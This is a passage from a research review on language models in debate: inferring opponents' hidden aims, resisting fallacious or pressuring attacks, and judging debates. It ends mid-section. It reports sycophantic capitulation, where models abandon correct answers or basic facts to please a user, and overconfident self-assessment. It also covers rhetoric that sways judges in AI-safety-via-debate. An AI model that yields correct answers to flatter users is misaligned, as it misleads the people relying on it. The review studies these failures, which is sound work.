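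Moore and colleagues suggest several reasons why o3 did better at persuading people than at persuading the program. People often volunteered what they wanted to know, tolerated irrelevant facts, and may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. The poor result against the program could also reflect trouble with planning or memory rather than with understanding minds. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may ask better questions. Because a model can win people over without finding out what they think, winning a debate is poor evidence that it understood them.

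### Games with a known hidden aim

An experimenter can check an estimate of someone's beliefs by asking them or by setting the beliefs in advance. Intentions in an ordinary debate are much harder to check. If con decides that pro opened with the argument about sales to distract the judge from traffic, nobody can tell from the transcript whether con is right. Pro could explain its choice afterwards, but it may have forgotten its reasons or prefer a more flattering explanation. A language model playing pro may never have had a plan beyond defending its side.

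Hidden-role games solve this problem because the experimenters assign the secret aims. In Avalon, most players are good and want a series of quests to succeed, while a few evil players want them to fail. Only the evil players know who is on which side. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 250 simplified games, each with three good and two evil players. One good player, the investigator, reads the players' discussion and the record of teams, votes and results, then names the two evil players among the other four. A random guess would be right one time in six.

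In one game, a two-player quest fails. One player accuses a member of the team, who deflects. The investigator marks the accused player as a strong suspect and infers that this player hopes the confusion will delay an accusation. The experimenters know the suspect's role, so they can check the verdict. A language model wrote the explanation of what the suspect hoped for, so the experimenters have no independent answer to check it against.

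The researchers held back 25 games for testing. The table shows how many times each model named exactly the right pair by the end.

| Model | Correct out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B, best trained version | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B, same prompt, untrained | 12 |

All the models did far better than chance, though models with neighbouring scores differed by only a few games. The quest results alone identify the evil pair in just 12 of the 250 games, so the models usually had to use other evidence. Training can improve this skill. In *AVCORP*, it raised the score by six games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), it raised an older Qwen model's accuracy at identifying each player's side in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. However, most players are good,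 so always answering "good" would be right more than half the time.

Language models wrote all the dialogue in Saad and colleagues' games. The best trained version was also tested on 20 games between people, which had an extra player and special roles, and it identified the evil players in 7. The untrained model identified them in 4 games with the same prompt and in 8 with a different prompt. Training improved the model's suspicions from round to round, but it's not clear that it improved the final verdict.

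The investigator in Avalon also has a much narrower question to answer than a debater does. It knows that there are exactly two evil players and what they want, so it has to work out only who they are. In a debate, everybody knows that the opponent wants to win, but not how it plans to do so. Catching a player in a lie doesn't prove that the player is evil, either. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) points out that players on both sides of Avalon may lie, and that evil players can mislead with the truth. Pro does the same in a debate if it quotes accurate sales figures to avoid talking about traffic.

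### Reading the mind or the message

A model that attributes an intention to an opponent may only be reacting to the opponent's wording. An aggressive speech can make the speaker seem to be hiding something, and a fluent model can always supply a motive. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much wording matters in negotiations where the experimenters knew each side's real priorities.

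Two language models negotiated over five issues. Each had a private table showing how many points it would get for each outcome. The researchers saved the transcripts of 160 negotiations and had one model infer from them what was worth the most points to a negotiator. They then changed one thing at a time while keeping the negotiator's offers the same.

- **Tone.** Rewriting the negotiator's messages to sound assertive or accommodating changed accuracy by 5.3 percentage points.
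- **Status.** Calling the negotiator senior or junior made no difference to accuracy.
- **The reader's own interests.** The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its own table matched the negotiator's priorities, and 51.6% when the researchers inverted the table. The transcript was identical, so a reader working only from the evidence would have given the same answers.

Wording therefore had some effect, but projection had more. The reader tended to assume that the other side shared its own goals. In the car-ban debate, a con side that cares most about the hospital might assume that pro fears the hospital argument most, even though pro already has its permits ready.

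The negotiators themselves identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When asked what the partner thought the negotiator's top priority was, they matched the partner's answer 72.5% of the time, even though that answer was often wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are better at following the conversation than at inferring what lies behind it. The reader model's stated confidence barely differed between right answers (0.54 on average) and wrong ones (0.52). All these answers came from that one model, and what a model reports about its partner may not be what guides its moves.

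A debate experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could give pro a secret aim, such as keeping the judge from thinking about traffic or preparing to ask traders to pay for buses. Con would name the aim and predict pro's next move before pro speaks again. The researchers could then reword pro's speech without changing the aim, and write a speech in the same style for a different aim. If con infers pro's intentions, its answer should stay the same after the rewording and change with the aim. The opposite should happen if con reacts to wording. If pro would have given the same speech under either aim, con should answer that it can't tell.

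Even when con correctly infers what its opponent intends, it may have produced that explanation after choosing its attack. Researchers could test this by replacing con's inference with a wrong one before it chooses. If con makes the same attack, the inference didn't influence it. ToMAP and BEDA come closest to this test, because their results changed when researchers removed or randomized the estimates of the other side. But those estimates covered what the other side knew or agreed with, not what it was secretly trying to do.

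## How models hold up when their own arguments are attacked

Suppose pro defends a ban on cars by arguing that it would raise sales, and con replies that sales rose just as fast in cities that kept their cars. If con's figures are right, pro should drop the sales argument and defend the ban on other grounds, such as cleaner air. But if con says the ban must be a bad idea because pro's speaker sells bicycles, pro should reject the attack. A debater has to distinguish the two kinds of attack, because conceding both would abandon a good case and resisting both would mean defending an argument that no longer works.

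A competitive debater can drop an argument but must keep defending its side of the motion. Researchers often write this rule into the prompt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the instructions forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Such a debate can't show whether a sound attack would change a model's mind, so most of the evidence comes from conversations where the model is free to concede.

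Standing firm can also persuade people when the model is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models discuss science and logic questions with people. A model that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time if nobody told them afterwards which answers were right.

### Early tests

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) introduced LOGICOM, a test in which one model tries to convince another of a contested claim, such as that declawing cats should be illegal. GPT-3.5 was the persuader, and its opponent was either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They debated 200 claims, for up to ten rounds each. In one condition the persuader wrote its own arguments, and in another a helper model rewrote them to include fallacies.

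On average, the ordinary persuader convinced GPT-3.5 of 29% of the claims, and the fallacious one convinced it of 37%. For GPT-4, the figures were 37% and 67%. Payandeh and colleagues report increases of 41% and 69% in their abstract, but these averages give increases of 28% and 81%.

The researchers also tested a helper that wrote fair arguments instead of fallacious ones. For 28% of the claims, GPT-4 accepted the fallacious version but resisted the fair one. The reverse happened for less than 1%, so the helper's involvement alone doesn't explain the difference.

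It is less clear that the fallacies convinced GPT-4. The helper was also allowed to use false information, so GPT-4 may have reasoned properly from made-up evidence. Models counted as "convinced" had not always changed their minds, either. Across all conditions, GPT-4 came to agree in only about 20% of the debates in which it had started by disagreeing. The claims also have no correct answer, so a model that changes its mind about one has not necessarily made a mistake.

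Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, avoided this last problem by using questions with known answers, and kept only those that ChatGPT had answered correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT then played a user who believed a wrong solution, and the two tried to agree on an answer. They discussed each question twice, with each side going first once.

In one maths problem, ChatGPT correctly worked out that somebody had 48 brownies left from an original 66. The user objected that 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies" and that the answer was therefore 480. ChatGPT apologised and agreed.

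ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer in at least one of the two conversations for 41.6% of the maths problems, 79.2% of the formal logic problems and 22.8% of the common-sense questions. GPT-4 did so less often, at 32.0%, 19.0% and 8.7%, but was tested on a smaller sample.

These failures occurred even when ChatGPT's original answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. The researchers had it solve each maths problem nine more times, and it had given way in 35.1% of the cases where it was right every time. They also read 30 of the failed maths conversations. In half, ChatGPT simply accepted the user's solution or criticism. In another 30%, it disputed something minor and missed the serious error, and in the rest it misunderstood what the user had said.

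### Fallacies against known facts

LoFa, the benchmark in *Truth or Sophistry?*, is a three-step test that uses deliberate fallacies and questions with known answers. Each of its 1,952 questions comes with about ten fallacious arguments, one for each type of fallacy the benchmark covers.

1. The model answers a question. If it gets the answer wrong, the test ends.
2. The model sees the wrong answer stated as a fact, with no argument. If it accepts this, the test ends.
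3. The model sees up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer, and has to answer the question again after each one.

One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen, and the fallacious argument for silicon is that sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The model passes if it never switches to the wrong answer, and saying it is unsure counts as a pass.

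The table shows how often each model withstood all three arguments, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of questions.

| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Slippery slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 26% | 59% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 20% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% | 29% | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 56% | 40% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 67% | 91% |
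| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 87% | 80% | 88% |

Larger Llama models resisted better overall, but even the largest gave in to equivocation about 70% of the time. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, but in LOGICOM it was easier to convince than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may be harder to argue out of facts than opinions, though the tests differ in many other ways.

GPT-4 resisted only 39.2% of appeals to authority on one of LoFa's four question sets, but between 71% and 79% on the other three. The LoFa paper highlights the low score and suggests that GPT-4's training made it too deferential, though it does not test the effect of training. On the set with the low score, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but not its resistance to appeals to authority.

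LoFa also shares a problem with LOGICOM. To make the arguments persuasive, the researchers had another model invent supporting "facts". A model could fail because it accepted this invented evidence, even if it can detect the fallacy on its own. A fairer comparison would add arguments that use the same invented facts without a fallacy. The six models tested are also old, and current ones would probably resist better.

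### Giving up obvious truths

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make models doubt or deny claims that a model should be especially reluctant to abandon because so much else depends on them. The claims were that two plus two is four, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

The researchers pressured the models without offering evidence against these claims. They appealed to trust, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions and criticised how it argued. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

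Researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. All sixteen gave way at least once. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough to sway all of them. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the premises behind these appeals and gave way only when the researchers added other kinds of pressure.

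This suggests that the newer models were harder to sway, but doesn't show by how much. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model failed in any run, so the results don't distinguish one failure from five. They also adapted the pressure to the model's replies, so the number of turns isn't a standard measure. They did not test people, and AI companies have released stronger models since February.

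How the models gave way matters more for debate. They first admitted that they couldn't prove their own reasoning reliable, then treated this as a reason to doubt the particular claim. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model chose the obvious response, which was to admit that it couldn't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway.

A debater needs to be able to hold a position despite an objection it can't answer on the spot, because it may still have good reasons for that position. Sokol and colleagues found that models held their position when they had a reply and withdrew when they didn't. Withdrawing for lack of a reply is often sensible on a disputed policy, but not on basic arithmetic.

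### Telling sound attacks from unsound ones

A model that never changed its answer would get full marks on LoFa, the core-belief test and Wang and colleagues' test. To find out whether a model can tell sound attacks from unsound ones, researchers also have to challenge it when it is wrong.

Disagreement alone is a poor reason to change an answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two very small models abandoned about 42% of their correct answers when a user objected, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones.

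Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how models respond to pressure without evidence and to evidence. When a model's answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure, and when its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence |
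|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models corrected their answers 7 to 15 percentage points less often when the same evidence appeared as the user's own opinion.

Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 33 points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. The models were small. The evidence notes also always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by accepting every note, whereas a debater also has to reject misleading or irrelevant evidence.

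Some larger models resist false claims and still accept corrections, but others don't. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports on more than 32,000 challenges to models' answers to questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions less than any other model tested, but it was also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 gave way almost as rarely and accepted corrections much more often. Counting only how often each model changed its answer would have missed this difference.

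### Answering attacks on character

Con can also attack the speaker, for example by telling the judge not to trust pro's sales figures because pro sells bicycles. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) divides the possible defences into three types.

- **Rebuttal:** "I don't sell bicycles."
- **Undercutter:** "The figures come from the tax office, so my business has no bearing on them."
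- **Counterattack:** "You own a car park."

The counterattack doesn't answer con's accusation, but Gajewska and colleagues treat it as legitimate in politics, where audiences weigh arguments by the speaker's credibility. A judge who stops trusting con will also give less weight to con's accusation.

The researchers took 97 attacks on character from US presidential debates and compared the candidates' replies with those of five models. Each model replied once as a generic debater and once in the role of the candidate under attack, with background from Wikipedia.

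| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

Gajewska and colleagues argue that safety training narrows the models' choices by teaching them to treat criticism of a person's character as abuse. This is plausible because companies train models to avoid insults. But the researchers did not compare the same model with and without safety training, so they have no direct evidence that the training caused the difference.

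The safety-training explanation is also uncertain for other reasons. As generic debaters, the models counterattacked between 3% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 24% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time, with Grok 4.1 at 23%. Differences in safety training could account for this range, but so could differences in ability or in how the models interpreted the prompt. With only 97 exchanges, the gap between the candidates and the two models that counterattacked most could be due to chance. When the models did counterattack, they were often openly aggressive, which would be surprising if training had made them avoid abuse.

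The labels are uncertain as well. One human expert, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 classified the replies, and both models were also among those tested. The expert's agreement with each model was moderately good (0.62 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect).

The results also don't show that the models defended themselves badly, because nobody measured which replies restored the speaker's credibility. A debater that answers the charge may do better with a judge who cares about the argument. Pro would probably do best to explain where the sales figures came from and then return to debating the ban.

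### Overconfident debaters

A debater needs to notice when an attack on its argument succeeds, even if it isn't allowed to concede, because this should change what it says next. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) looked for signs that models notice in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a study of 60 debates between ten models. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100%.

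After the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, the models gave themselves an average 72.92% chance of winning. That rose to 77.67% after the rebuttals and 83.26% after the closings. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and should average 50%, however good the speeches are. By the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance.

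When the models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, so their overconfidence did not come only from underestimating weaker opponents. Even when they were told in the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, estimating their chance of winning at 65% on average, though individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

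If both sides become more confident after attacking each other, at least one is giving the other's attacks too little weight. In the car-ban debate, the pro side might become more confident of winning just after con has shown that sales rose equally fast elsewhere. Pro might then use its closing to defend the sales figures instead of switching to its clean-air argument.

But the experiment doesn't show that models fail to recognise good attacks. A debater could recognise one and still expect to win, perhaps because it overrates its own reply. Prasad and Nguyen also had no reliable way to tell who had won, because their LLM judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. So they couldn't check whether confidence rose less after a strong attack than after a weak one. A debater's stated confidence also didn't always match its private reasoning.

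The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence comes from discussions in which models work together on a question. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by about 10 points when the group's answer was wrong and by about 6 when it was right. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model that reviewed its own work was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After a debate, the gap was 1.4 points.

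Models give up correct answers easily in some experiments and become overconfident in others, which may be because their roles differ. Training encourages chatbots to agree with the user, while debaters are prompted to win. In either role, a model can respond without working out whether the attack is sound.

Prompts can limit overconfidence a little. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to think about why they would win and why their opponent could, the debaters' confidence rose by only about 3 percentage points during the debate, compared with 10 or 11 in most of the other experiments. But they started at 67% and finished at 70%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

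## How judges decide whether an attack succeeded

Debaters tend to overrate their own chances, so someone else has to decide which attacks worked. Suppose pro argues that a car ban would raise sales and clean the air. Con replies that sales rose just as fast in cities that kept their cars, and that many patients have to drive to the hospital. Pro answers that patients can have permits, but the debate ends without a reply to the point about sales.

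The judge has to match each attack to the argument it targets. Con's comparison with other cities undercuts the sales argument but not the one about clean air. The judge also has to notice which attacks went unanswered. Pro answered the point about the hospital but not the comparison, so the sales argument fails. The judge then has to weigh cleaner air against the nuisance of permits. Pro probably wins, although con made the best attack in the debate.

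A judge who overlooked the comparison, which was the only refutation, would also vote for pro but would still count the sales argument in pro's favour.

### Calculating strength from a map of the arguments

A formal argument graph records which arguments attack or support others, and a formula then calculates each argument's strength. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). Every argument starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its final strength depends on the arguments that attack or support it.

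- **Attackers only:** multiply the starting score by (1 − strength) for each attacker.
- **Supporters only:** multiply (1 − starting score) by (1 − strength) for each supporter, then subtract the result from 1.
- **Both:** do both calculations and take the average.

The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the main claim, so an attack that has already lost strength does less damage.

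| Argument | Role | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A. Random tests deter drink-driving | Main claim | 0.49 |
| B. A review found that drivers' fear of being caught helps to reduce crashes | Supports A | 0.50 |
| C. Countries with random tests have seen no real fall in drink-driving | Attacks A | 0.75 |
| D. A study in Maryland found that checkpoints had no deterrent effect | Supports C | 0.50 |
| E. Alcohol-related crashes were 20% lower in US states with checkpoints | Supports A | 0.25 |
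| F. Repeat offenders are unlikely to respond to the tests | Attacks E | 0.50 |
| G. Canada's justice department found random tests more effective than other measures | Supports A | 0.25 |
| H. Police catch most drink-drivers in other ways | Attacks G | 0.50 |

For the main claim, the attack from C gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.125. The support from B, E and G gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.859. The average is 0.492, so the debate barely changes the claim's score from its initial 0.5.

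Argument F is a poor attack. Even if repeat offenders ignore the tests, crashes could still have fallen by 20% because other people drank less before driving. The formula halves E anyway, because nobody replied to F. Any reply at all would have lowered F to 0.25 and raised the main claim to 0.504.

With equal starting scores, the formula's result depends on who had the last word on each point, whether or not they were right. Giving F a lower starting score would fix this, but someone would first have to judge how good an attack F is.

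Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models rank arguments as the formula does. They gave four models from 2024 the arguments in each debate as a numbered list, without the links, and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. With a plain request, average agreement was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The best prompt, which included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, raised agreement to 0.46 on 19 short debates and 0.35 on the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*.

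The prompt asked the models to consider logical strength as well as the links, but the formula started every argument at the same strength. A model that recognized argument F as weak would have scored lower for it, so low agreement here doesn't prove that the models judged badly.

The same experiment tested whether models can match attacks to their targets. In the short debates, they scored 0.71 at recovering the links between arguments when given the three worked examples and 0.31 without them. A score of 1 would mean finding every link and inventing none. Each argument in these debates attacks or supports at most one other, which makes the task easier than usual. In a longer car-ban debate, con's comparison could undermine pro's claims about sales, jobs and tax revenue at once.

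The models also seem to have relied on the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the links, Llama 3 70B's agreement with the formula fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

### Judging one speech at a time

Long debates make it harder to keep track of what each side has answered. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM judge that takes notes.

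1. The model reads one speech together with its notes on the earlier speeches, and writes notes on the new one.
2. After the last speech, it turns all the notes into an analysis of the debate.
3. It uses the analysis to score each debater and name a winner.

Debatrix analyzes argument, sources and language separately and combines the three analyses at the end. For championship debates, it also analyzes clash, meaning how the debaters engage with each other's points.

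In the car-ban debate, the notes on con's speech should mention the comparison with other cities, so that when the model reaches pro's reply, it can detect that pro never answered the comparison. If the notes leave the comparison out, the model can't recover it, because in these experiments it was not given the earlier speeches again. R-Debater's summary of the globalisation debate had this kind of omission.

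Liang and colleagues tested Debatrix on 22 championship debates, each with four teams. A prediction counted as correct if it named any winning team, and 16 of the debates had two winners. Debatrix, running on GPT-3.5, was right 52% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4 reading each debate in one go.

Picking a team at random would have been right 43% of the time, so GPT-4 did worse than chance and Debatrix only slightly better. Always picking the second team to speak would have been right in 16 of the 22 debates (73%), although nobody could have known that beforehand.

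GPT-4 did badly because it favoured teams that spoke late. It judged each debate three times, and in 56 of the 66 verdicts it chose the team that spoke last. In the other 10 it chose the other late team. Liang and colleagues suggest that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody gets to reply. With a judge like GPT-4, con could save a weak attack for the end and win with it. A judge therefore has to consider why an attack went unanswered. Pro's silence about the comparison counts against pro only if pro had a chance to respond.

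The other test used 100 written debates from a website where users vote on the winner. Liang and colleagues scored a pro win as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a con win as 1. They measured error as the typical distance between prediction and result, multiplied by 100. Debatrix had an error of 42.2 and GPT-4 had 44.8. Calling every debate a tie would have given an error of 48.2.

The users also voted separately on which side had the better arguments, and this vote best reflects whether attacks succeeded. Debatrix's error on it was 47.5, while calling every debate a tie would have given 47.2. This measure favors ties, because a tie is never more than half wrong. Still, the result is little evidence that Debatrix could identify the side that had argued better. Both language models are old, and a current one might do much better with the same method.

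### Scoring logic and facts separately

InspireScore, the scoring system that Li and colleagues used to test R-Debater, comes from *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It gives each side six scores between 0 and 1 and averages them. A language model directly rates emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance to the topic, and more structured checks produce the other two scores.

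- **Facts:** A model splits the speech into separate factual claims and compares each with web search results. The score is the share of claims that it judges to be true.
- **Logic:** A model translates the speech into formal logic and applies rules of inference. The score is the share of the speaker's conclusions that follow.

Logic therefore makes up only a sixth of the total, and the check covers only part of what makes an attack succeed. Suppose pro never proposed abolishing cars, but con says that pro wants to, that rural families can't live without them, and that voters should therefore reject any plan to abolish them. The conclusion follows well enough, and the point about rural families may be true, but neither check, as Wang and colleagues describe them, compares an attack with what the opponent said.

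Three people with debating experience rated both sides in 100 debates between language models. InspireScore's overall scores correlated with theirs at 0.64, compared with 0.39 for Debatrix and 0.11 for GPT-4o. InspireScore's error on the website debates was 35.4, well below Debatrix's.

The individual scores matched human judgement less closely, with correlations of 0.45 for emotional appeal, 0.34 for logic and 0.23 for facts. Agreement was therefore lowest on logic and facts, the two scores most relevant to refutation. Wang and colleagues take the low correlations as evidence that the six scores measure different things. But the logic and fact checks may instead be unreliable, or people may be poor at judging logic and facts in a long debate.

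This matters more when models are trained to raise their InspireScore. In the InspireDebate method, small models first imitate debates written by GPT-4o, then learn from pairs of speeches to favour the one with the higher InspireScore. They can also search the web while debating. Human raters gave all four trained models much higher marks overall, but the gains in logic varied. Phi-3.5 mini's rating for emotional appeal rose from 0.48 to 0.84, while its rating for logic rose only from 0.49 to 0.51. Llama 3.1 8B improved a lot on both, with logic rising from 0.35 to 0.59.

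### Do LLM judges agree with people?

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 language models as judges of single speeches, using 631 speeches collected for IBM's Project Debater. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The best models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

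The stronger models ranked the speeches similarly to people but gave lower scores. Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4 on average, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a primitive 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average score people gave them. An LLM judge could therefore be useful for ranking speeches even if its scores mean something different from a person's.

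Some of the agreement on ranking probably comes from easy cases, such as telling an expert's speech from GPT-2's. More importantly, these were all opening speeches, with no opponent to answer. Sternlicht and colleagues show that models can recognise a good speech, but judging a rebuttal also requires comparing it with the speech it attacks.

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, studied 51 whole debates, most between a person and a model. In all but ten, the AI debaters followed rules for moves such as making, challenging and withdrawing a claim. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time.

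Five professional annotators picked out the arguments in each debate. They marked whether the reasons supported the claims and whether the speaker had dealt with any counterarguments, rated each argument's strength, and named a winner. Four models did the same. The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments (0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 agreed with them only at chance level on whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments.

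The models' verdicts also often didn't match their own ratings. When people named a winner, they chose the side whose arguments they had rated stronger in total 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so only 35% of the time. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since one decisive refutation can outweigh several decent points. But people and models judged the same debates, so this can't easily explain why mismatches were so much more common among the models. The models also named the second debater, usually an AI, as the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

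De Wynter and Yuan's experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that models can debate persuasively without understanding the debate, because they deliberately used different models for debating and for labelling. GPT-4 Turbo might have understood the debates that DeepSeek R1 labelled badly. Some of the models also often ignored the requested answer format, which may have lowered their agreement even if they understood the debates.

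People who agree about the arguments can still disagree about who won. The annotators' agreement on the winner was only 0.41. Two judges may both accept that con's comparison refuted the sales argument but disagree about whether clean air is worth the trouble of permits. An LLM judge that disagrees with one person's verdict may have made a mistake, or may just have weighed the remaining arguments differently.

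### Six judges that passed a reply for the wrong side

In one case from the 2025 Touché competition, judges failed to connect a reply with its target. In the competition's debate task, a system argues with a simulated user, using arguments from a database. Human annotators pass or fail each reply on four measures taken from the philosopher Paul Grice: quantity (saying enough but not too much), quality (being truthful and well supported), relation (being relevant) and manner (being clear).

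Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, describe a debate in which the user says that photographs from space disprove the system's flat-Earth view. GPT-4.1, which was supposed to oppose the user, replied that photographs alone may not be proof, but that navigation and the different stars visible from each hemisphere also show that the Earth is round. Although the reply was accurate, the annotators failed it on all four measures because it argued the user's side. Six LLM judges passed it on all four.

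The judges may never have seen what the user said. In the prompt printed in the paper, the system's reply fills both the space for the user's argument and the space for the counterargument. If the software had the same error, the judges saw a clear, accurate paragraph about the Earth and could not tell that it was on the wrong side. The fault would then lie in the experiment rather than in the models' ability to follow a debate.

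The judges' other results were also poor. The competition scored judges by combining the share of acceptable replies they passed with the share of their passes that were correct. A baseline that apparently passed every reply scored 0.67, while the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.64. On quality, the baseline scored 0.38 and the models scored between 0.21 and 0.29.

These judges often agreed with each other despite disagreeing with the annotators. The scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 correlated at 0.84, and those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o at 0.77. A panel of LLM judges can therefore look reliable because its members make the same mistakes. The LLM judges rated all six of Miyaguchi and Johnston's debating systems above the organisers' simple baseline debater, but the human annotators rated only two of them above it.

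### Changing verdicts with rhetoric

Human judges can also reward an argument for how it sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an October 2026 experiment that measured this using four detective stories with known solutions. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. One side correctly accuses his mother of keeping him at home, and the other accuses him of faking his disappearance.

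The researchers had language models write a plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four techniques.

- **Anchoring:** The speaker keeps returning to a fact from the opening and treats it as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Fallacies:** The speaker uses one of seven types of bad reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** The speaker dresses up ordinary points, so that a witness's mistake about the time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
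- **Verbosity:** The speaker makes the argument longer by adding another reason.

Each technique was applied to the correct side in some versions and to the wrong side in others, which produced 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right.

Together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the side using the techniques would win about 59% of the verdicts. The estimated effects were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

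Some of this shift may be reasonable. The verbose speeches contained an extra reason backed by facts from the story, and judges can sensibly give more weight to a side with more evidence.

The experiment also left out one of debate's main safeguards, the opponent's chance to reply. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but kept the other side's as they were, so the opponent couldn't point out the new straw man or translate the jargon. The result shows that unchallenged rhetoric can sway people, but a debater that spotted the trick might have cancelled the effect.

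When asked afterwards, 30% of people who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side using the techniques. They judged that side correct 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the techniques may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People chose the right culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder.

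The researchers also collected verdicts from six language models, but only to select debates for the experiment. They kept a manipulated debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Every manipulated debate had therefore already swayed at least one model, so the 8.6-point effect may be larger than it would be for unscreened rhetoric. For the same reason, the models' verdicts can't be used to measure how easily models are swayed. The researchers had planned to compare people with models but did not analyse that comparison.

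The readers' explanations suggest that few were tracking attacks and replies. Of 242 people who explained their choice, 92 relied mainly on who had the opportunity to commit the crime and 56 on physical evidence. Only 17 mainly discussed how well the two sides had argued. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, so relying on that evidence may have been a good strategy.

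### What a win rate can show

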